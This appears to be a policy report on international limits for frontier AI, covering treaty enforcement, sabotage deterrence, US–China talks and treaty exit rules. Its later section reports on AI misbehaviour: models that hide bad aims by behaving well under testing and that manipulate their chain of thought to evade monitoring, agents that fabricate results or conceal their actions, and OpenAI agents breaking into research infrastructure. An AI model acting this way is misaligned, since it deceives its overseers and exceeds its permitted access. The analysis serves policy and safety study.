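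Enforcement of nuclear rules has had mixed results. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but the country carried out five more tests by 2017. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

Sanctions had more success with Iran, at least for a time. They helped bring about a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted wider inspections and limits on uranium enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. Under the deal, once a participant complained, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto helped enforcement instead of blocking it. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, and the sanctions returned despite objections from Russia and China.

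Bombing Iran's nuclear sites left inspectors knowing less about its nuclear program. In June 2025, Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The last estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant that day. The IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

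A strike on a data center could have a similar result. It would destroy the chips, but the developer might already have copied the weights elsewhere, and the attacked country would probably expel the inspectors who could look for the copies.

### Force as a last resort in the MIRI draft

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets members take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, including countries that never joined. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member needs credible evidence that the work is under way or about to start. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

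The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must try to limit harm to civilians. The attacker may not annex territory or seek to change a government. It must publish, immediately or as soon as security permits, a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

Scher and colleagues made these rules explicit because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think clear conditions make abuse less likely. But each government decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the review may come only after the damage is done. Either the United States or China could also veto a ruling against itself. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so a country outside the agreement could treat the strike as an ordinary attack and strike back.

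### Deterrence through sabotage

Deterrence might also work without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers will threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could start by secretly degrading a training run and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers.

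MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier projects are vulnerable because their data centers are too large and hot to hide easily and most developers have poor security. They want states to agree on which activities would provoke sabotage, especially fully automated AI research, and to let others verify what they are doing. This is meant to give governments some years to build a more stable system.

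Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, divides the prediction into three steps and gives a personal estimate for each. China would have to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (70%). It would then have to delay American development by at least six months through sabotage (60%), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). The chance that all three happen is

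0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

Analysts at the research organisation RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the project and make it more expensive, and that warnings could steer developers away from the riskiest methods. These effects would make MAIM useful even if it fails as pure deterrence, but states would have to carry out the attacks they threaten.

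### Escalation, ambiguous evidence and the law

A cyberattack can escalate into a larger conflict, particularly between nuclear powers. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learn to resist hacking and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat will be missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that agreed steps reduce it. They also advise states not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. That advice conflicts with the need to stop criminals and foreign spies from stealing model weights, because the weaknesses that let rivals sabotage a project may also let thieves in.

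Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would also replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint. Both approaches avoid leaving data centers open to attack, though restraint requires each side to believe the other.

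*Ambiguous evidence.* A government would have to act on incomplete intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China buying many chips for an ordinary cloud service, which the United States might mistake for a superintelligence project. It could also miss a real breakthrough that needed little new hardware. A simple rule shows why high stakes make mistakes more likely. If a strike would work, a state that compares only costs and benefits attacks when

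chance that the threat is real > cost of attacking ÷ loss from doing nothing

If a state thinks ignoring a dangerous AI project would do ten times as much harm as attacking it, the state needs to be only slightly more than 10% sure that the project is dangerous to justify an attack. At that level of certainty, about nine in ten attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear attack provides such a line, while AI research advances gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can also deter, since no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on the US power grid would bring a nuclear response. Vagueness may discourage a state from approaching the line, but it does little to prevent an attack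 based on a false alarm. Better verification, which Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend, would do more.

The UN Charter permits self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack. Training a model is not normally an armed attack, but Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger could justify acting in self-defence earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja say that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that accepted rules will change as governments understand the stakes. These are arguments for new law. A treaty among some states cannot create that law for the others, because the Charter overrides conflicting treaties and states outside the treaty have not consented to it.

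Cyber operations are somewhat easier to justify legally. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* finds that most would probably fall below the threshold for a use of force, although other rules would still apply. Bombing, by contrast, can start an armed conflict. According to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, Iran started one with both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain when it struck Amazon data centers there in 2026. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that some banks in the Emirates had outages afterwards. An attack on a shared data center can therefore harm many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

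### Models that anyone can download

Inspectors can stop a training run, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and someone leaked them online about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

The hardware limits in the MIRI draft would not prevent people from running large models either. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one ordinary drive. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so someone could run the model on a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring.

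Enforcement has to come before a model's weights are released. A government could require a licence to publish the weights of models above a certain level of capability, and could test how easily someone could remove their safeguards. After release, authorities can order hosting platforms to delete the files and prosecute people who sell dangerous versions, which reduces casual use. They can also restrict access to the large groups of chips needed to improve the model or run millions of copies. Against the remaining users, governments have to rely mainly on defences such as fixing software flaws and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

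Open-weight models let universities and smaller countries study and adapt AI without depending on a few companies, and these restrictions make that harder. A licence requirement is easier to justify for models with a demonstrated ability to cause mass harm than for open-weight models in general.

### Secret projects run by member states

A government can sign an agreement and then break it, using its police and secrecy laws to protect the banned project. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s while running a secret weapons program with tens of thousands of staff. In 1989, the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described the program. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership mostly in private, and Russia acknowledged the program in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and the other members had no easy way to punish a nuclear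 power.

The MIRI draft is meant to make such defections easier. Members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and help them travel safely, and contracts that forbid reporting a violation would have no effect. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent a 1992 US law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet and Baltic scientists.

If a report proves true, leaders might weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and racing openly, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Ending the agreement immediately would free every other developer from its limits because of one violation. A better first response would be to demand access to the site, shut down the chips and suspend the violator's access to new hardware, while keeping everyone else's limits in force.

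### How a national government can punish a company

A government has much stronger tools against a company on its own territory. It can fine the company, withdraw its licence, make it pay for harm or ask a court to stop a project. Police can enter the building if managers refuse to comply.

Fines work best when they exceed what the company gains from breaking the rules. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay the US government $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without permission. The EU can fine an AI developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but a company that expects a breakthrough to be worth far more may risk the fine.

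Licences let a regulator act before anyone is hurt. In 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. An AI regulator with similar power could halt a training run without first proving that the model would cause a disaster.

Liability usually takes effect after the harm is done. It mainly gives developers a reason to prevent accidents small enough for them to pay for. Courts can issue emergency orders within days if someone brings them evidence in time and the law clearly forbids what the company is doing.

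A treaty can require each member to use these powers against its own developers. International penalties would then be needed mainly when a government refuses to act or is itself the developer.

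## Getting rival powers to agree, and planning revision and exit

Limits on frontier AI need the consent of the United States and China, because either country could withstand most penalties that others might impose. In 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits.

### The US–China record in 2026

Shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under the previous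 US administration.

President Donald Trump was less enthusiastic in public, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

Both governments then published accounts of the visit. The Chinese one, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue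 amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but it does not appear in the Chinese text. The term could cause confusion, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond today's.

On November 10, Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks, and Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but also that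 the United States had tightened its chip export limits just before the meeting.

The next day, Bessent described a further agreement in a television interview. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In one, humans must take part in "any military decisions" that involve AI, and in the other, before any "major military operation". Only the first would cover a drone that chooses a single target. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting says only that AI should stay under human control, and mentions no agreement on military decisions.

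| Point | Written or spoken | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | In both governments' written accounts from September | The agenda, and any duty to act on what the parties learn |
| Incident channel | In both written accounts from September | Which incidents count, who staffs the channel, and what follows an alert |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's prepared remarks, as an expectation | Which tests, and who would run them |
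| AI under human control | Xi's position, in the Chinese account | What it would require of a developer |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, but not the Chinese account | Whether it covers all decisions or only major operations |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports from Shenzhen | What they are |

By late November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi could put more in writing in December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

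### Moving toward limits in stages

Rivals who don't trust each other can start with small commitments and use the results to decide whether to make larger ones. In Appendix C of their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues describe one such path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and research on verification, then share confidential information, and then negotiate limits while testing ways to check them. Once a full agreement was in force, countries would work to solve alignment and prepare for a cautious restart.

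The same idea suggests five practical steps:

| Step | Place in the draft's scenario | What the parties learn |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Secure channels between senior officials, in stage two | Whether the other side answers, and what it considers serious |
| Shared tests | A separate list of immediate measures, which proposes common evaluation standards with China for risks such as biological weapons | Whether two teams get the same result from the same model |
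| Declarations of large data centers | Yearly confidential reports and advance notice of major training runs, in stage two | Whether the reports match what each side's intelligence agencies already know |
| Pilot inspections | Trials of methods for checking how chips are used, in stage three | Whether the equipment works, and how much secret information it exposes |
| Limits | Negotiation in stage three, entry into force in stage four | Whether each side will give up something valuable |

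An incident channel is easy to set up, but it can fail when the parties need it most. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The AI channel needs named staff on both sides, a deadline for replies and examples of reportable incidents. Officials could start by deciding whether OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would have required a notice.

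Pilot inspections have a good precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such tests but had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to verify it. The trial helped them settle the dispute, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. A similar trial for AI could put meters and inspection devices in one American and one Chinese data center running harmless work.

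Early steps build trust only if a cheater would find them hard to complete. Suppose each government thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is sincere, and a sincere government passes a given check 95% of the time. If a cheater passes only half the time, then by Bayes' rule

confidence after two passes = 0.95² ÷ (0.95² + 0.5²) = 78%

In the earlier example of two states that would both prefer to be careful, each state needed to be at least 68% sure that its rival would be careful too, so two checks would be enough. But if a cheater passes each check 90% of the time, even ten passes raise confidence only to 63%. Polite meetings are this weaker kind of check and reveal less than accurate declarations of data centers, because a government planning to cheat can attend every meeting.

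Taking the steps one at a time could also be too slow. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, the capacity of the largest AI data center would grow about 116-fold before any limit applied if the first four steps took a year each, and about 11-fold if they took six months each. Governments can save time by preparing inspections while they are still agreeing on tests.

### Which countries should start

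| Starting group | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | They have about 82% of recent AI computing capacity | Their rivalry can stop the talks, and other countries have no say |
| Middle powers | They can begin without waiting for either government, and some make essential chips or equipment | They host few of the projects they want to limit |
| The United Nations | Every country takes part, which gives the rules legitimacy | Agreement is slow, and the United States opposes global governance of AI |

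Scher and colleagues favour starting with the United States and China. They estimate that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the two would need to bring in other countries during that time. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to follow once the two leading powers agree.

Middle powers started with the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. They can develop tests, fund verification research and require safety evidence for access to their markets. Countries that supply chipmaking equipment could go further and refuse to sell it, but they would risk retaliation from whichever power they cut off.

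China is also building a coalition. Roytburg reports that the World AI Cooperation Organization, launched in July, has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents itself to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If a regime begins with only American allies, many other countries may already have joined China's coalition.

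The negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) combined all three approaches. Ireland, a small neutral country, began promoting the idea at the UN in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the text and presented identical drafts in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won promises of help with civilian nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. AI negotiators could divide the work similarly. The United States and China would have to settle the limits, since nobody else can make them effective, but other countries should be able to change the draft before it is final.

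### Inducements to join

Countries that give up the right to build frontier AI will want something in return. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They also propose pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for their own projects.

Such an offer could require fairly little computing power. One percent of the estimated capacity of the Colossus 2 data center, divided among 100 countries, would give each about 150 H100-equivalents, enough to run roughly nine copies of Llama 3.1 405B. The countries would also need trained people, reliable electricity and models that work well in local languages.

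How governments share computing power affects safety. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Members of an AI regime could reduce the risk of similar misuse by offering access to cloud computing instead of chips, because a provider can cut off a user who breaks the rules. Poorer countries may object that this leaves them dependent on the provider's government. A compromise would be to place monitored data centers in several regions and give the countries there a share of control.

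Xi's main requests in September included looser chip controls, but these may be losing value as a bargaining tool. Bessent said, according to Reuters, that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, as it tried to build its own supply. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, more advanced chips could still be a strong inducement. Selling them before reaching an agreement would shorten the American lead without getting anything in exchange.

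A promise to share the benefits of advanced AI could also reduce the temptation to race. In the earlier example with two states, a state no longer gained from cheating on a careful partner once losing the race was worth more than about 14% as much as winning it. The winner might break its promise, but governments could make the promise more credible by giving other members shares in AI companies or control over some data centers before anyone wins.

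### Public support and US politics

Polls suggest that many people would accept strict limits on AI. The table below covers surveys by the Future of Life Institute, the polling company YouGov, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation and the Pew Research Center. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such limits, commissioned the British poll.

| Survey | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
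|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% chose "never" or "not until it is proven safe and controllable" |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law forbid the development of "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% in favour |
| University of Maryland, early 2024 | About 3,600 registered US voters | Should the United States work to create an international agency to regulate large AI projects? | 77% in favour |
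| Pew Research Center, spring 2025 | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries | Do you trust these powers to regulate AI effectively? | Median of 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China |

The wording affects these results. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. British respondents were not asked whether the ban should apply if other countries continued. The Maryland question comes closest to describing an international regime, and respondents read arguments for and against the proposals before answering. Pew's results suggest that a regime run only by the United States and China would begin with little public trust. Finke also warns that data are sparse in most countries, so these polls cannot show that the world's public supports a treaty.

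Trump's position is a larger obstacle in the short term. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). This position leaves room for incident warnings and perhaps shared tests, but is hard to reconcile with inspections or limits on training.

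Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

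The bill has not become law, and if a president vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. A treaty would need a president willing to negotiate it and two thirds of the Senate, which normally means support from both parties. The bill is therefore better evidence that a ban has entered mainstream politics than that the United States is close to adopting one. It may still affect diplomacy, because Chinese negotiators have more reason to prepare for limits if a future American government might propose them.

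### Deciding when to relax the limits

A country may refuse to join if it cannot see how the restrictions would end. In a study of exit from AI agreements, Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly covered members leaving early.

Finke assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap training compute and would raise the cap in steps. A condition for raising it should meet four criteria:

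- **Accuracy:** it tracks the real level of risk, even if companies try to meet it without making AI safer.
- **Verifiability:** all parties can tell whether someone has met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state can still leave if its view of the risks and benefits changes.
- **Precedent:** earlier agreements have used something similar successfully.

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates seven options:

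| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
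| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness means better alignment and a society better able to withstand AI's effects. It is the only option that Finke rates high on accuracy, but it is hard to define in terms that everyone can check. In one study Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to break a model's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have done so too soon.

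An absence of incidents is easier to check as a condition for lifting the limits, but a government that wanted to keep them could cause an incident on purpose. A safe record with today's models would also be little evidence that stronger ones were safe. Another possible condition is the creation of a global development project, which could proceed more cautiously than competing companies. But any country whose participation was essential could then keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

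Finke therefore recommends agreeing on the limits first and setting the conditions for relaxing them later. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but Finke would apply the limits from the start because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

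A fixed term lets companies prepare for the end of the limits. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's AI computing capacity would increase about 119-fold in five years. A training halt would probably reduce demand for chips, but suddenly ending the limits could still allow an enormous jump in the scale of training. Raising the cap in small steps, with tests after each, would reduce that danger.

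The default outcome also gives power to any country that wants the agreement to end. Under Finke's plan, that country could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely. The treaty could also keep the limits in force for a year or two after a failed vote, so that no country gained immediately from a deadlock.

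### Withdrawal and expiry

A state may also want to leave while the limits are in force. The two proposals treat this very differently:

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that threaten the country's supreme interests |
| Notice | Four months | Twelve months |
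| Chips in the departing country | No special rule | The country gives up or disables large groups of chips under supervision |

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data center. Since the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

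A longer notice period protects the countries that stay. If a departing state kept 300,000 H100s, it could match GPT-6 Astra's training compute in about three months. It would then have a new model about seven months after giving four months' notice, or about 15 months after giving 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this in their draft by having the chips removed first. A government that has decided to race may refuse to hand them over, so the rule depends on whether the other members can enforce it.

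The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a state can exploit an exit clause. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003, it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. An AI treaty should state that a suspended notice lapses and that a new one starts the full period again. It should also keep inspectors in place until the period ends.

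The NPT also shows that a trial period can lead to a permanent treaty. It had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. By then, they had long experience with the inspections and could judge what they would lose without them.

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had a 15-year term. It expired in December 2009, before its replacement was ready, and inspections stopped for more than a year. The replacement, New START, took effect in 2011 for ten years. The United States and Russia extended it by five years only days before it was due to expire. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A fixed expiry date makes governments decide whether to renew a treaty, but they may be on bad terms when the date arrives. Parties to an AI treaty could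 begin renewal talks two years before it expires and let inspections continue during the talks.

### Can a treaty keep up with AI?

Critics of a treaty can point out that AI changes faster than diplomats work. Even the modest US–Chinese incident channel had no public rules two months after the governments announced it. A treaty that took years to negotiate might regulate training methods that developers no longer used.

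Keeping technical details out of a treaty's main text can make it easier to revise. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries would not have to ratify a new treaty each time the technical body adjusted a limit, though the Executive Council could veto the change. Changes to the treaty's purposes or voting rules would need a formal amendment, which would take effect once the council agreed unanimously.

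The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar division. If its executive council recommends a technical change and no member objects within 90 days, the change goes through. Members used this kind of procedure to add the nerve agents known as Novichoks to the treaty's lists after an attack in the English city of Salisbury. The addition needed no new ratifications, but it did not take effect until June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

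An AI treaty could update its rules faster by scheduling changes in advance. For example, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could fall by a factor of three each year, to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, unless members voted to stop it. If members delayed a decision, the stricter limit would take effect. The schedule would be too strict if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, so members would need an easy way to pause it.

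Technical revisions cannot fix every gap. Governments would probably insist on negotiating some changes, such as limits on inference, as new commitments. Domestic law can also block an update. In 2006, a US appeals court ruled that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about a pesticide was not enforceable in American courts. Each country's law would therefore have to specify in advance which changes its regulator must apply automatically and which need a legislative vote.

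## Which failures each approach can prevent

Even if countries keep a treaty up to date and obey it fully, it may be unable to prevent some disasters. The same is true of developer safeguards. The table shows whether each approach can prevent each of five failures. It separates regimes that supervise developers from those that halt development because their results often differ.

| Failure | Developer safeguards | International supervision | International halt |
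|---|---|---|---|
| A model with bad aims passes every test | Only better alignment or stronger containment would help | Inspectors who use the same tests would pass it too | Prevents it, if the limit is low enough and everyone obeys |
| A careless developer overtakes a careful one | No power over the rival | Works if all the leading countries take part | Works on the same condition, but a secret project gains more |
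| Someone steals a model's weights, or the developer releases them | Good security prevents many thefts | Can require security and license releases, but cannot recall copies | Prevents stronger models, but old copies remain |
| A government deliberately misuses AI | A company can refuse, unless the government compels it or builds its own model | Can forbid the misuse and sometimes expose it | Limits future models, but not the use of existing ones |
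| An oversight body is wrong or abused | There is no such body, so nobody corrects the developer either | Appeals and second reviewers can limit the damage | One mistake affects every project |

### A model whose bad aims pass every test

A model might learn an aim its developer did not intend and behave well whenever it could be under test. Developers hope to catch this by reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. If training never rewards or punishes that text, the model has no direct incentive to hide its intentions there. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls reading the chain of thought OpenAI's primary way of checking alignment but reports that the company can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting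 better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

Developers have already caught models acting against their users' wishes. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 such incidents, including some in which agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. Nobody can tell from these incidents how many others went unnoticed.

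There are also mathematical limits on what a tester can prove. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results showing that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently complex program, whether it will always behave as required. A finite number of tests cannot establish this for an unlimited range of situations either. These results concern the worst case, so engineers may still be able to verify a narrow system with a precisely defined task.

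International supervision does not remove this problem. Suppose regulators license ten models, every developer obeys every rule, and each model independently has a 1% chance of having dangerous aims that the tests miss. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Stricter rules can reduce the number of attempts to build dangerous models, and better containment can limit what a misaligned model does. But once a regime permits a model that could escape its containment, safety depends on whether the model is aligned. A halt avoids this dependence only if governments set the limit below the dangerous level, which nobody knows in advance.

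### A careful developer overtaken by a careless one

A developer can slow its own work but not a rival's. After discovering in July 2026 that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but this did not oblige any other company to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the world might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt.

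Restricting one model can shift work to others, even within a single company. In August, OpenAI limited research on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power given to these models fell by 59% in the following week, and that other models took up about 85% of what this freed. A regime that pauses one kind of training should therefore specify what developers may do with the freed chips.

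Anthropic has acknowledged that companies cannot solve this problem separately. Scientific American reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that the company said in June the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI objects that wanting the option differs from asking for a pause, and concludes that companies will not lead a slowdown.

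The clearest advantage of international rules in preventing failures is that they can bind careless developers as well as careful ones. A national law can do this only for developers within its jurisdiction.

### Stolen or openly released weights

Good security can prevent many thefts of model weights, but alignment gives little protection once the weights are stolen. An international regime could set minimum security standards and license the release of dangerous weights, though neither measure would recover copies already stolen or released.

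Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such restrictions would give at most a few months before others matched the capability. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months in cybersecurity broadly supports their argument. A limit that also applied to the developers of open models could give much more time.

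That would require a restriction that even some worried developers do not support. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic as saying in the summer of 2026 that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But Amodei warned that people could use AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

### Deliberate misuse by a government

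Alignment can make misuse by governments worse, because a model that reliably does what its developer intends is a better tool for censoring citizens or attacking a neighbouring country.

A private developer may refuse to help its government, but the government has ways to respond. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

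Courts could therefore at least examine what the government had done. They would offer less protection in a country without independent judges, or against a state project that needed no private company. A treaty could forbid particular uses and protect people who report them, but nobody has a reliable way to see what a capable state does with its own models. A halt would keep the tools from becoming more powerful, but governments could still use today's models for surveillance.

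### An oversight body that is wrong or abused

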